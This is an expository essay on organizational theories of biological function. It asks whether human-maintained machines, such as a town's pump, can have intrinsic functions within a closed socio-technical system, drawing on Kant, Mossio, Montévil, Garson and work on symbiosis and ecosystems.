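# Human-maintained machines and the organizational closure of socio-technical systems

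## Why a watch is said to have no function of its own

In the philosophy of biology, a theory of function explains what it means for a part to be *for* something, as a heart is for pumping blood. In organizational theories, one family among several, a part has a function when it helps maintain a system that in turn maintains the part. Hearts meet this condition, but machines seem not to, because people build and repair them. But people also depend on machines, and some arrangement of people, machines and institutions might keep itself going in roughly the way a body does. It is hard to tell whether any arrangement does this, and discussions of the question usually start with an old comparison between a watch and a tree.

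### Kant's watch

In section 65 of the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant compares a watch with an organism. One wheel of a watch moves another but does not produce it. The parts exist for the sake of one another but not by means of one another, and their cause lies outside the watch, in a being who built it from an idea of the whole. So a watch does not make other watches, replace lost parts, correct defects in its original construction, or repair itself when it goes wrong.

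A tree does these things, within limits. It produces other trees of the same kind, and it grows by turning outside matter into its own material. Its parts also keep one another alive. The tree produces its leaves, but it dies if it loses them repeatedly.

Kant set two requirements for what he called a natural purpose. The first is that the parts must be possible only through their relation to the whole. A watch meets this requirement, since a gear wheel makes no sense apart from some clockwork. The second is that the parts must be cause and effect of one another's form, which a watch's parts are not. *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, a paper on the modern revival of the idea, follows the philosopher Philippe Huneman in calling the first requirement the design criterion and the second the epigenesis criterion. Epigenesis here means an organism's activity of maintaining, adapting and developing itself.

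Kant treated the concept of purpose as a guide to inquiry that human understanding cannot do without. He did not claim to have discovered purposes in trees, and he declined to say what makes organisms possible in themselves. The philosophers who now build on his contrast want purposes to be a fact about how certain physical systems maintain themselves, and for this they need arguments that Kant does not supply.

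### Intrinsic and extrinsic function

An *intrinsic function* is one that a part has because of what it does for the system that maintains it, regardless of what any designer or user intends. An *extrinsic function* is one that a thing has because someone outside it made it or uses it for a purpose.

Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms ≠ Machines*, argues that a machine works towards the ends of its maker or user, while an organism acts to keep itself in existence. Much of his case rests on maintenance. Someone outside the machine has to determine when a component is defective and repair or replace it in time, whereas in an organism all of this happens internally. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin, an elephant's heart pumps blood for the good of the elephant, while the pump in an air conditioner circulates cooling fluid to help the machine perform, which benefits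 whoever bought it.

The same thing can have both intrinsic and extrinsic functions. Nicholson grants that farmers who domesticate an animal give it functions it would not have in nature. The legs of a plough ox serve the farmer, but they still carry the ox. So the fact that a watch has an extrinsic function, which nobody doubts, does not show that it lacks an intrinsic one. The claim is that a watch has only the functions people give it.

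That claim does not hold on every theory of function. The two best-known theories can both give functions to the parts of a watch.

On selected-effects theories, a trait's function is the effect that led natural selection to favour its past instances. Hearts are for pumping because pumping helped ancestral animals survive, and a heart that cannot pump is malfunctioning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, Ruth Millikan extends this to artifacts, which get their functions when people copy a kind of object for its effects. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, object that such functions are facts about history alone, so knowing a part's function reveals nothing about what the part now does for its system.

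Causal-role theories, which go back to Robert Cummins, define a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it, regardless of the part's history. On this view, a gear wheel has a function because it contributes to keeping time. Mossio and colleagues think this definition is too broad, because hurricanes also have levels of organization, yet few people would say that the air currents in a hurricane have functions. They also argue that the theory provides no principled way to tell a function from a harmful or irrelevant effect. Some defenders accept this and reply that a theory of function is not meant to settle which capacity matters, because that depends on what the investigator wants to explain.

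Selected-effects theorists ask why a part is there, and causal-role theorists ask what it does now. The organizational account, a third option, explains both in the same way. It starts from Larry Wright's formula: the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. Selected-effects theorists take this causal loop to run over many generations. Mossio and colleagues locate it within the organization of a living body, where the heart pumps blood, the pumping keeps the body alive, and the living body maintains the heart.

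### The three conditions

On their definition, a trait T has a function in a system S if and only if three conditions hold:

- **C1.** T contributes to the maintenance of the organization of S.
- **C2.** The organization of S exerts constraints under which S produces and maintains T.
- **C3.** S is organizationally differentiated: it generates distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

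A heart meets all three conditions. It pumps blood, which carries nutrients to the cells, removes waste, and helps keep temperature and acidity steady. The body grows and repairs the heart, and it also grows many other organs that do other jobs. C1 does not require a part to be indispensable. Eyes have a function even though blind people survive, because people who lose their sight have to find other ways to move about and get food. Mossio and colleagues call this a shift to another "regime of self-maintenance". Likewise, showing that people could manage without a machine would not by itself show that the machine has no function.

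A candle flame is a harder case because it helps to maintain itself. It keeps the temperature high enough for combustion, vaporizes wax, and creates a current of air that brings in oxygen and removes the products of burning. The combustion in turn sustains the flame. But all its chemical species, however many there are, converge on a single pattern, and nobody can assign them separate contributions. The flame therefore fails C3, and its components have no functions.

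Oxygen that an animal breathes meets C1 and C3 but not C2, because the animal does not produce it. Mossio and colleagues call such things *useful* rather than functional. We can say what oxygen is for in an animal, but the animal's need for it does not explain why oxygen exists. In a similar example from Kant, pines thrive in the sandy soil that the retreating sea left in the north, but this gives no reason to think that the sand is there for the pines.

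Under the original wording, oxygen arguably becomes functional once the system includes the plants that make it. Under the later wording, it does not. In *Functions, organization and etiology*, Mossio and Saborido (2016) require under C1 that the trait exert a *constraint*, meaning something that changes how a process runs while remaining unchanged by that process on the time scale at which it runs. An enzyme meets this requirement, but oxygen does not because respiration uses it up. They also replace differentiation in C3 with organizational closure, the condition in which a system's constraints maintain one another, and drop the word "produced" from C2, which now requires only that the organization maintain the trait. This last change could be the important one for machines, because a town could buy its pumps abroad and still meet C2 by keeping them in repair.

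If the system is the watch and the part is one of its wheels, C1 fails because the wheel helps the watch keep time, but keeping time does not keep the watch in existence (if anything, running wears it out). C2 fails for Kant's reason. C3 also fails. The parts of a watch differ from one another and do different jobs, but C3 requires the system itself to generate those parts, and a watch generates none.

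The result changes somewhat if the owner is the system and the whole watch is the part. The owner is differentiated, and the watch may even help to maintain the owner, who catches the train and keeps a job because of it. But the owner's body neither makes nor mends watches, so C2 still fails. By these conditions, a watch is useful to its owner's body but has no function in it, much like oxygen.

### The argument, and the word "outside"

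The case against the watch can be set out in steps:

1. A part has an intrinsic function only if some system that it helps to maintain also produces and maintains it.
2. A watch does not produce, repair or replace its own parts. People do.
3. Those people are outside the watch.
4. So no system that the watch or its parts help to maintain also produces and maintains them.
5. So the watch and its parts have no intrinsic function, and whatever functions they have are extrinsic.

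Step 4 does not follow. Premises 2 and 3 show that the watch itself is not a system of the required kind, but leave open whether something larger is. Step 4 also requires the premise that the people who make and mend watches are outside every system that watches help to maintain. That is a much bigger claim, and it can't be established by examining the inside of a watch.

The word "extrinsic" is misleading. A heart cannot grow or nourish itself unaided and depends mostly on the lungs, the gut and other organs to keep it going. Nobody concludes that its function is extrinsic, because these organs all belong to one body. Kant wrote that a natural purpose must be possible "without the causality of the concepts of rational beings external to itself", but this leaves open which system those beings must be external to. Someone who repairs a watch is outside the watch but may be part of the same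 workshop, firm or town.

The missing premise may well be true of a pocket watch, since it is hard to name a system whose upkeep depends on one. But suppose a town's pumps supply drinking water to the engineers who repair them. The pumps then help keep their repairers alive, so the fact that repairs come from outside the pumps no longer settles whether the pumps have a function of their own. Finding out whether the town is a self-maintaining system in the required sense would require examining the town itself.

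Some of the literature already allows wider system boundaries than the watch argument suggests. Semen does nothing to maintain the animal that produces it, so Mossio and Saborido explain its function by appealing to an "encompassing system" that includes both parent and offspring. The precedent is limited, because parent and offspring share one kind of organization and a pump and an engineer do not. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, do not object in principle to closed ecosystems, though they think closure beyond the biological realm is "highly unlikely". However, they count a system as non-biological only if no living systems are among its constitutive constraints. A waterworks taken together with its engineers does not meet that condition, so their doubt does not apply to it.

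Philosophers also disagree about why artifacts have no function of their own, though this has gone largely unremarked in the case of the watch. Nicholson excludes machines because they depend on outside agents for maintenance. Mossio and colleagues suggest in a note that artifacts might differ from biological traits because, once a self-maintaining organization has produced them, they do not depend on it for maintenance. These reasons conflict. A stone hammer left in a field stays a hammer for centuries and so fits the second description, while a power station needs constant attention and fits the first. But if the people who maintain the power station belong to a self-maintaining organization, then the station depends on such an organization for its upkeep, and the second reason no longer excludes it.

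A defender of the watch argument can cite Kant's example of a house that brings in rent. The house causes the income, and the thought of the income caused someone to build the house. This loop runs through an idea in the builder's head, and Kant classes it as human art. Most loops between people and machines also run through ideas. Engineers, for example, mend the pumps because they understand what pumps are for. Whether that disqualifies these loops depends on whether an intention can play the role that C2 requires, and the wording of C2 leaves this open.

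Mossio and colleagues expect their account to yield a single theory of function for biological traits and artifacts, but they leave the detailed examination of artifacts for later work. They allow that a nose may have the secondary function of supporting eyeglasses in a more complex regime of self-maintenance, but do not say whether the eyeglasses have a function too. However, they also note that every known closed and differentiated system is living.

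Anyone judging a particular arrangement of people and machines therefore faces four questions. Should it meet the conditions of 2009, the later version with closure, or a stricter test? Where is its boundary, and why does that boundary include the repairer but exclude, say, the supplier of spare parts? Are the human parts whole people or the things they do and say, and are the mechanical parts single machines or the series of machines to which each belongs? If the arrangement passes, what follows for the machines, and for the people who would then also be parts of it?

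## How to test a system of people and machines for closure

The version of the organizational account that defines closure in terms of constraints is the easiest to apply, because Montévil and Mossio (2015) set out formal definitions for it in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*. They wrote the definitions with cells and bodies in mind and do not discuss waterworks. But the definitions mention only processes, constraints and time scales, so anyone who can list these for a group of people and machines can try applying the definitions to it.

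### The definitions

A process A → B turns A into B over a characteristic time τ. Something, C, is a *constraint* on that process at time scale τ if it meets two conditions. First, the process turns out differently with C than without it. Second, the features of C that make this difference stay the same while the process runs.

Blood vessels meet both conditions. They direct oxygen close to every cell instead of leaving it to diffuse, and their shape stays the same in the time blood takes to go round the body, though it changes over longer periods. An enzyme also qualifies, because although it changes briefly when it binds to the molecule it works on, it returns to its original state by the end of the reaction. Something is a constraint only in relation to a particular process and time scale. For example, a drill bit is a constraint on drilling one hole, but not on drilling a thousand, because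 that many holes would wear it out.

Since constraints wear out, something has to repair or replace them. A constraint C *depends* on another constraint D when D acts on a process that produces the features C needs to do its work. For example, an enzyme depends on ribosomes and messenger RNA because they guide its production without being consumed by it.

In this sense, one machine depends on another only if the other helps maintain it, not merely supplies it with material. If a mill makes flour and an oven bakes it, the baking depends on the milling, but the oven does not depend on the mill, because the mill does nothing to keep the oven in existence. Montévil and Mossio draw this distinction for chains of reactions, and it rules out many apparent loops among machines. Forty machines on a production line may pass parts to one another without any of them maintaining another.

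C depends *directly* on D when at least one relevant feature of C depends on D and no later process on the same time scale helps maintain that feature. For example, an enzyme's final shape depends directly on the proteins that fold it. The shape depends only indirectly on messenger RNA, which acts earlier, although the number of enzyme molecules depends on messenger RNA directly.

A set of constraints has *overall closure* if every member meets two conditions:

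1. It depends directly on at least one other member.
2. At least one other member depends on it, directly or indirectly.

The set has *strict closure* if it also meets a third:

3. There is no way to split it into two closed sets.

Montévil and Mossio add the third condition so that the definition picks out a single system rather than two independent ones. When they write "closure" without an adjective, they mean strict closure.

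A system can be closed and still depend on things outside it. In a diagram of five constraints, for example, three form the closed set. Of the other two, one only helps maintain the set, and the other is only maintained by it. Matter and energy also pass through a closed system all the time, as food passes through an animal.

Each constraint in a closed set has two time scales, the one at which it works and the one at which something else produces or repairs it. Montévil and Mossio point out that a closed set must contain at least one constraint that works faster than its own repair and at least one that works more slowly. This is because a constraint's repair scale is the working scale of whatever maintains it, so in a simple loop the differences between the two scales add up to zero. Unless all the scales are equal, some differences must be positive and others negative.

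A familiar case is a machine that does its work faster than it is maintained. A pump moves water by the minute, and an overhaul takes a day. The reverse case, in which something is maintained faster than it does its work, is easier to miss. A steady supply of water keeps an engineer alive through the day-long overhaul. Similarly, a cell makes the enzyme alkaline phosphatase in much less time than it takes for bone to mineralize, a process the enzyme controls.

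The water cycle is a loop without closure. Clouds turn into rain, rain into rivers, and seawater into clouds again. Because each stage turns into the next, none stays unchanged while acting on another, so none is a constraint on the others. The ground and the sun shape the flow, but the cycle does not maintain them. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) excluded the water cycle for the same reason in *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*.

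Montévil and Mossio remark in a note that a computer's components do not disintegrate when someone takes the computer apart, whereas the existence of an organism's parts depends on the whole. They offer this as an intuition, and it is unreliable as a test. A bone can last for centuries after death ends its repair, yet they count bone structure among the things a body maintains. A circuit board in a drawer likewise persists without repair. Taking a computer apart also tests only the computer, not the wider system that maintains it. If a data centre lost its technicians and suppliers, its boards would fail one by one and nobody would replace them.

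### The procedure

These definitions can be turned into a test to carry out on paper.

1. List the constraints. For each one, name the process it acts on, and check that the process leaves it unchanged while it runs. Fuel and raw materials usually drop out here.
2. Give each constraint its working time scale and its repair time scale.
3. Draw an arrow from D to C wherever D acts on a process that produces, repairs or replaces C. Mark the arrow as direct if D acts on the last step.
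4. Strike out every constraint that receives no direct arrow from another on the list, and every constraint that gives no arrow to another. Repeat this until nothing more drops out, because each deletion can leave some other constraint without a maintainer or with nothing to maintain. Whatever remains has overall closure.
5. Check whether the remainder splits into two sets that would each survive step 4 alone.

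An incomplete list can make the result wrong. Montévil and Mossio concede that any actual description of closure in a living system is partial, and they call the complete set of mutually dependent constraints a "theoretical horizon". A town is no easier to describe completely than a cell. If someone overlooks an arrow, the test may wrongly remove a constraint, and that removal can lead to several more.

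The period of observation also matters. For an adult mammal, Montévil and Mossio recommend covering both processes that take a fraction of a second and processes that take a substantial part of the animal's life. Water mains can last for decades, so an inspector with only one year's repair records might find no work on them and wrongly strike them out at step 4.

### A town and its pump

Montévil and Mossio do not work through a case with machines, so this example is invented. In a small town, people (P) and institutions (I) maintain each other. People staff the institutions, which train and certify people. People also maintain a set of machine tools (T) and a pump (M). The tools restore the pump's worn parts, and the pump supplies the people with water. Someone cleans a watch (W) that sits in a drawer and maintains nothing. Assume for now that all these dependences are direct and that there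 are no others.

| Constraint | Maintained by | Maintains |
|---|---|---|
| People (P) | I, M | I, T, M, W |
| Institutions (I) | P | P |
| Tools (T) | P | M |
| Pump (M) | P, T | P |
| Watch (W) | P | nothing |

The watch drops out at step 4. The other four all give and receive, so they have overall closure. To see whether they split, note that a closed set needs at least two members, since each member has to depend on another. That leaves three ways of dividing four constraints:

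- {P, I} and {T, M} fails because the pump does not maintain the tools.
- {P, T} and {I, M} fails because the tools do not directly maintain the people.
- {P, M} and {I, T} fails because institutions and tools do nothing for each other.

So P, I, T and M have strict closure. On the organizational account, the pump therefore has an intrinsic function, to supply water, even though people repair it. Artiga (2011), in *Re-Organizing Organizational Accounts of Function*, writes that artifacts need human action, an external element, for their maintenance, whereas cultural practices repair themselves from within. The town's pump fits both descriptions, because it is an artifact and the people who mend it belong to the practice it helps to sustain.

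Now suppose the town automates its waterworks so that the pump also maintains the tools (its control system might run their servicing, for instance), and nothing else changes. P and I still maintain each other, and now M and T do too, so the set splits into {P, I} and {M, T}. On a literal reading, automation has ended the strict closure of the four, although the people still service the pump and drink the water.

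We should not take this result at face value, partly because it depends on how finely we list the parts. If we count the pump and the tools as a single constraint, "machinery", there are only three members, too few to split into two closed sets. Montévil and Mossio allow this kind of grouping when several constraints act along one chain of processes.

The literal reading also includes sets that it should exclude. Suppose P and I maintain each other and a rocket, which brings replacement parts to a machine on the Moon. That machine and its tools maintain each other, and nothing returns to Earth. The set cannot be split into an Earth half and a Moon half, because the rocket maintains nothing on Earth and has no maintainer on the Moon. No other split works either, so the five constraints count as strictly closed, even though the people get nothing from the Moon.

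The literal reading also does not fit how Montévil and Mossio use their own definition. They treat two symbiotic organisms that depend on each other directly as one closed system, although each would be closed in isolation. They wanted to exclude pairs of *independent* systems, and the automated town is not such a pair.

A condition closer to this aim would be that we can get from every member to every other by following the arrows, which graph theorists call being strongly connected. The town meets this condition both before and after automation, and the Moon base does not. Joint closure would then end when support stops in one direction, for example when the machines no longer need people. That would be a real change in the town, whereas the literal split can appear or disappear when we change the list.

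In a *process-enablement graph*, an arrow means that one process makes another possible. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) adapts the 2015 definition to these graphs, and the resulting class is much narrower, because only cycles count as strictly closed. The town would fail this test even before automation, because its people give and receive maintenance along several routes, and most living things would fail it too. Montévil and Mossio observe that a set in which each constraint depends on only one other forms a single chain, whereas in biology many constraints depend on the same cell membrane or the same ribosomes. Cycles may be the right building blocks to study, but anyone who reports that a town is strictly closed should state which of these conditions it met.

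### Hunters and cooks

The assumption that every dependence is direct is harder to defend. Montévil and Mossio discuss a group of humans in which some members hunt and others cook, and suppose that both activities act as constraints on the flow of energy and matter. The members depend on one another, but the dependence on hunting is "presumably" indirect, because other processes come between the hunt and anyone's nourishment. They conclude that such a group has overall closure but not strict closure, but they say the case needs a finer description, which they leave for later work.

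People depend on the pump indirectly, as they do on the hunters. It brings water to a tap, but people still have to drink the water and their bodies have to absorb it. Machines often depend on people directly, since the fitter who tightens the last bolt performs the last step of the repair. Many systems of people and machines probably have this asymmetry, and if so, the hunting case is the main obstacle to calling them closed.

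This obstacle is smaller than it looks, though, because the definition requires each member to receive some maintenance directly but allows it to give maintenance indirectly. The pump can therefore stay in the set if something else in the set maintains the people directly. Institutions might do this. If only certified engineers may open the pump, then issuing the certificate is the last step in giving someone a feature that the work requires. If we mark the pump's arrow to the people as indirect and leave the other arrows unchanged, the original four members still meet all three conditions.

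The hunting case adds the rule that systems already closed by themselves form one larger closed system only if each depends directly on the other. Hunters and cooks fall under this rule because every human body is closed. The pump and the tools in the original town do not, because they cannot maintain each other. After automation, the pump and the tools can maintain each other, and the people depend on them only through the water supply. By the hunting rule, the town then consists of two systems that help each other. So automation might end joint closure after all, but the reason would be how the people and the machines are connected.

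The whole case then depends on directness, and Montévil and Mossio acknowledge that they give no theoretical justification for it. They suggest that a highly integrated organization needs close control over the maintenance of each constraint, which a looser dependence would presumably not provide. This may be true of cells, but it is possible to have close control without performing the last step, or the reverse. A water utility that adjusts its supply every hour controls it closely, even though drinking is the last step. A contractor who tops up the pump's oil once a year performs a last step but controls very little.

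The condition is also hard to apply consistently. If hunting is indirect because cooking follows it, then cooking is indirect too, because digestion follows that. Within a body, the lungs help the liver only through the heart and blood vessels, yet nobody concludes that the lungs and liver belong to different systems. Which step comes last also depends on how the steps are described. Grouping hunting and cooking together as "providing food" removes one of the steps that made hunting indirect.

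In the 2013 paper, Mossio and colleagues defined closure without any such condition. They required each constraint to depend for its maintenance on another constraint that depended on it in the same way. Hunters and cooks would presumably meet this requirement.

Still, Montévil and Mossio had a reason for tightening the definition. A town depends on farms, farms depend on tractor factories, and the factories depend on towns. If indirect dependence were enough, closure might extend to most of the economy, and finding it would tell us very little. Requiring direct dependence prevents this by excluding loose but mutually beneficial exchanges. This is a good reason for some condition on how tightly the parts are connected, but it doesn't show that the condition should apply to the last step.

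It is probably best to run the test both with and without the directness requirement. If a town passes only the looser test, its people and machines keep one another going, but we still wouldn't know whether they form a single system, as the organs of a body do.

### Whether too many things are closed

The opposite worry is that closure is too easy to find. Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, calls this the liberality objection and traces it to counterexamples by Christopher Boorse. In one, a laboratory hose springs a leak, and the escaping gas knocks out every scientist who tries to seal it. The leak persists because it knocks out scientists, but that is not its function. A software fault that blocks the update meant to remove it would be similar. The 2015 definitions handle both cases quite well because they require at least two constraints that maintain one another, and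 each case has only a single fault that nobody manages to remove.

Garson's own counterexample is panic disorder. Someone who has had a panic attack becomes watchful for odd bodily sensations and misreads them as signs of catastrophe, which brings on further attacks. The person also avoids whatever seemed to cause the first attack, such as a yoga posture, and so never discovers that it was harmless. These parts of the disorder contribute in different ways and sustain one another. Yet psychologists almost universally describe panic disorder as involving dysfunction, and it seems wrong to say that an attack has the function of making people watchful.

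A defender could count only contributions to the survival of the whole organism, but Garson replies that this defeats the purpose of the theory, which its defenders want to be general enough to cover ecosystems. Restricting functions to the parts of organisms would also mean that the town's pump had none, even if the town passed every test for closure.

Garson aims his argument at the 2009 version, but his example may also meet the 2015 definitions. A false belief about yoga can last through an attack and influence its course, so it looks like a constraint, and the habit of avoidance helps preserve the belief.

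Physical examples may be even simpler. Artiga imagines a water cycle that keeps a stick and a large leaf in place, while they help keep the cycle going. He is willing to say they have functions, and worries more that the 2009 wording would give functions to the drops of water too. The 2015 definitions exclude the drops because the cycle transforms them. But if the stick pinned down the leaf, and the leaf turned the current away from the stick, the two might be closed.

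Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, gives two replies to Garson. The first is that panic disorder is a mere cycle, like billiard balls bouncing off one another forever on a frictionless table, where the bouncing does not make or maintain the balls. The comparison is doubtful, because avoidance helps to maintain the false belief, while the balls would still exist if the bouncing stopped.

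Rider's second, more ambitious reply is that closure should be read as a general model, and that Garson is wrong to treat it as a definition that a single counterexample can refute. Rider relies on the biologist Richard Levins, who held that a model can be general, realistic or precise, but cannot fully be all three. Carnot's idealized heat engine helped people understand real engines, even though it was never a plan for a working one. We should likewise judge closure by the research it guides. One of Rider's examples is a study of breast tissue, in which researchers grew cells in a three-dimensional culture and used the theory to decide which constraints to vary.

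Rider also imagines a nation whose members direct one another by two-way radio to build the infrastructure they all rely on. If the radios fail, the building projects go wrong. A closure model of tissue might explain tumours as a similar failure of coordination, but a badly built bridge is not a tumour. Rider does not count this mismatch against the model, because any general model leaves out some of the differences between the systems it covers.

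Garson had already answered the charge that he was relying on intuitions. He notes that defenders of the organizational account use intuitions about flames and hurricanes to support their own conditions. He adds that panic disorder is real, and that his verdict on it follows how scientists talk about function.

If Garson is right, the town's pump does not acquire a function merely by belonging to a closed system, though it might acquire one through selection. Garson accepts that the parts of tumours have functions, because cancer cells vary and the ones that resist treatment survive to multiply. A pump design might have a function in a similar way if towns had kept the designs that supplied water well and abandoned the others. On this view, the closure test is irrelevant to function, although Garson allows that the theory might explain something else, such as biological individuality.

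If Rider is right, we can call the town closed when doing so helps us understand it. For example, the model might show that losing the tools would eventually stop the pump, cutting off water to the people who could make new tools. But usefulness alone doesn't establish that the pump has an intrinsic function, since it may be just as useful to describe the pump *as if* it had one. Rider notes that the theory is meant to describe how living systems really are, not just to help us think about them. The modelling defence protects closure from odd counterexamples, but it makes a finding of closure weaker evidence about function.

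Montévil and Mossio take a stronger view than either. They hold that constraints subject to closure constitute functions, so if the town is closed, its pump has a function. But anyone who applies this view to machines must either accept that there are functions in panic disorder, and perhaps in the stick and the leaf, or find a further condition that rules out those cases but not the pump.

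## Where to draw the boundary when the parts are organisms

The people in the invented town are organisms, and their bodies would count as closed systems even without the waterworks. Anyone who tests the town for closure therefore has to decide whether closed systems can be parts of a larger closed system and, if so, where the larger one ends. Biologists face the same question about symbiotic partners, animals and their microbes, and ecosystems, and a few researchers now ask it about the whole Earth.

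### The largest closed system

Montévil and Mossio see a dilemma in the fact that every description of a living thing is incomplete. If a partial description is enough to establish closure, then the heart and lungs count as a closed system, because each helps maintain the other. If a complete description is required, nothing counts as closed, because nobody has one. They therefore ascribe closure only to the *maximally closed* system, which includes all the mutually dependent constraints in the available description. Under this definition, the full set of organs is closed, but the heart and lungs alone are not, even though they depend on each other.

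This rule provisionally places a foundry that casts spare parts for the pump inside the town's boundary if the town also helps to maintain the foundry, and outside if the town only receives the parts. Neither who owns the foundry nor how far it is from the town affects the result.

If two organisms depend on each other, the maximally closed system contains both, and neither is closed by itself. Montévil and Mossio point out that organisms constantly depend on each other, so most of them would lose the property that was supposed to distinguish organisms. People would lose it too. For example, a farmer with her own well might be a closed system, but she would stop being one if she moved to town and took a job at the waterworks that supplied her water.

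The rule also leaves some cases undecided, such as the automated town, where people and institutions form one half and the pump and tools form the other. If the whole town is closed, then under the rule neither half is, so the town can't be split into two closed sets and meets the definition. If each half is closed, the town can be split and fails the definition, so there is no larger closed system to rule out the halves' closure. Both answers are self-consistent. Only the directness rule decides between them, so the doubts about directness also make it uncertain where the system ends.

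### Partners of different kinds

In mutualistic symbiosis, organisms of different species benefit each other. Aphids, for example, live on plant sap, which contains too little of several amino acids that animals cannot make. *Buchnera* bacteria, which live inside specialized aphid cells, make these amino acids. The aphid shelters and feeds the bacteria and passes them on to its young. Unlike parent and offspring, an insect and a bacterium have different kinds of organization, so closure apparently does not require the parts to be alike.

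Montévil and Mossio assume that symbiotic partners depend on each other directly, but they do not work through a real case. The aphid does not obviously meet this condition, because its own cells perform the last step of turning the amino acids into protein. A strict reading of directness might therefore exclude a textbook symbiosis as well as the town, which is a reason to distrust that reading.

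They also want the partners to remain distinguishable inside the larger system, so they propose a measure called the *tendency to closure*. It uses an imaginary box that starts inside one partner and grows until it contains both. K(V) is the number of the larger closed system's dependences that take place inside a box of volume V. This number never falls as the box grows, so they use its rate of increase, δK(V, l), sorted by the spatial scale l over which each dependence extends. In their example, two cells share two functions. The rate rises as the box fills the first cell, peaks when the box contains the whole cell, and drops sharply just beyond it. The same happens at the second cell. The two shared functions appear separately, at a larger spatial scale.

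In the town, the count would rise sharply at each person, because a body contains a huge number of parts that maintain one another, and it would drop again at the skin. It would barely change at the pump, which has only a few dependences, mostly on its tools and crew. But a low count does not exclude the pump from the system. In the two-cell example, each cell is also more complex than the system they form together, and the larger system is still the maximally closed one.

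The measure suits cells better than towns because it assumes that dependences have locations. It is hard to say where a licensing rule is located, or where a repair happens if an engineer in another city restarts the pump over a network. Choosing the starting box also requires some prior idea of where the organisms are, as Montévil and Mossio acknowledge.

### Turnover and nesting

A *holobiont* is a host together with its microbes. The Hawaiian bobtail squid hatches without the glowing bacterium *Vibrio fischeri* and picks it up from seawater. The bacteria settle in an organ on the squid's underside, where their light helps hide the squid's silhouette from predators below. They also trigger changes that bring the organ to maturity, and the organ feeds them. Every dawn the squid expels most of the bacteria, and the rest multiply to replace them by nightfall.

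A partnership can persist while individual partners come and go. The constraint on the squid's light is the population of bacteria, and no single bacterium has to stay. Similarly, a waterworks keeps running when engineers retire and new ones take over. Montévil and Mossio note that whether something counts as repair or replacement depends on how one describes it. A body repairs its enzyme populations and tissues by replacing individual enzymes and cells, just as replacing a worn-out pump repairs the waterworks.

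Derek Skillings and other philosophers have debated whether holobionts are individuals or ecological communities. Closure does not settle this for holobionts in general, because a host also carries microbes that do nothing for it. The test would exclude these microbes, as it did the watch in the drawer, and leave a system smaller than the holobiont. A host and microbe that together form a closed system also don't have to reproduce as a unit. The squid's young get their bacteria from the sea, while the aphid's get theirs from their mother, and this affects whether selection can act on the pair.

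The cells of a body are a different case. A single epithelial cell has a negligible effect on insulin levels, and one cell cannot give a blood vessel its shape. According to Montévil and Mossio, cells usually act as constraints on the body's processes only in groups, as tissues and organs. The body maintains each cell but doesn't usually depend on any particular one. Without mutual dependence to merge them, the two closures stay separate, and the cell's is *nested* in the body's. Montévil and Mossio suggest that two closed systems form two levels of organization when they are separate and nested in this way, and that biology probably has few such levels.

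A large city fits this pattern quite well. If it has three hundred water engineers, losing one makes little difference, so the constraint is the workforce and each engineer remains a closed system within the city. But if a village's one engineer is the only person who can mend the pump, repairs stop when she leaves, so she is herself a constraint and her position is more like a symbiont's. The theory seems to imply, strangely, that hiring a second engineer could change whether the first is a closed system.

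Whether someone's contribution is negligible also depends on the process and the time scale. One engineer may have no effect on a city's water supply over a year but be essential to a repair tonight. Corti (2023), in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, observes that the appropriate viewpoint for identifying a constraint depends on the observer's explanatory goals. Even if the process fixes the time scale, as is usually argued, someone still has to choose the process.

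### Ecosystems

Nei Nunes-Neto, Alvaro Moreno and Charbel El-Hani extended the organizational account to ecosystems in 2014. They define an ecological function as a precise effect that an item of biodiversity has by constraining the flow of matter and energy in a closed ecosystem. Such an item could be a population, for example, or a group of species with the same role. Their example of an ecosystem is a bromeliad, a plant that collects a small pool of water among its leaves, together with the organisms that live there.

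The theory is easiest to follow by tracing carbon through a simple food web. Plants take in carbon dioxide and build the carbon into their tissues. Animals eat the plants and build some of that carbon into their own bodies. Decomposers break down the dead plants and animals, releasing nutrients the plants need. All three groups return carbon dioxide to the air through respiration. Each group limits the paths the carbon can take and relies on the others to continue.

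This looks much like the water cycle. A leaf cannot be a constraint on the caterpillar that eats it, since the caterpillar uses it up. The theory has to rely on groups here, as it does with cells, because a population of oaks can lose leaves all summer and still be there in autumn.

The directness requirement is harder to meet, because the caterpillar still has to digest the leaves and the oaks' own roots take up the nutrients. If food webs like this one are closed, they are closed in the looser sense, so a town that meets only the looser standard has no weaker a claim to closure than a forest does.

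Christopher Lean objects that organizationally closed ecosystems are rare. He thinks the theory assumes an older view of ecology, in which interactions between populations keep a community stable. Many ecologists now describe communities as open collections of species that move around a larger region, partly at random. When one set of species replaces another, the community's causal structure may change too. Lean therefore expects closure mainly in small systems with a few populations living close together. If he is right, finding closure in a bromeliad gives little reason to expect it in a forest.

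Defenders of the theory reply that species can arrive by chance and still come to depend on one another, and that a closed system does not have to include everything that affects it. To find larger candidates, they propose looking for *modules*, groups of species with more links to one another than to the rest of the network. Jens Olesen and colleagues examined 51 networks of plants and pollinators, covering almost 10,000 species, and found that 29 were significantly modular. The modules contained 32 species on average.

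This weakens Lean's point about size but does not refute his claim that closure is rare. On average, about 40% of the links in the modular networks ran between modules, and a link between two species does not show that each maintains the other. The defenders concede that someone would still have to establish closure inside each module. Similarly, a map of a region's trade could suggest where one town's economy ends and another's begins, but it would not show that either town maintains itself.

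Another response is to require less of the theory. *Why the liberality criterion is dysfunctional for theories of ecological function* argues that a functional description is adequate if it helps people understand the phenomenon. This resembles Rider's defence of closure as a model and has the same limits.

The ecological theory comes closest to machines when its defenders extend it to nonliving things. In some ecosystems, plants have traits that make them burn more readily, which affects how often fires occur, and the fires allow new growth. The defenders say fire has a function there because the ecosystem partly controls it and depends on it. But if fires occur regardless of what the plants do, they are only an outside condition. For the same reason, nitrogen-fixing bacteria have a function, while lightning that fixes nitrogen does not, even if the plants benefit equally from both.

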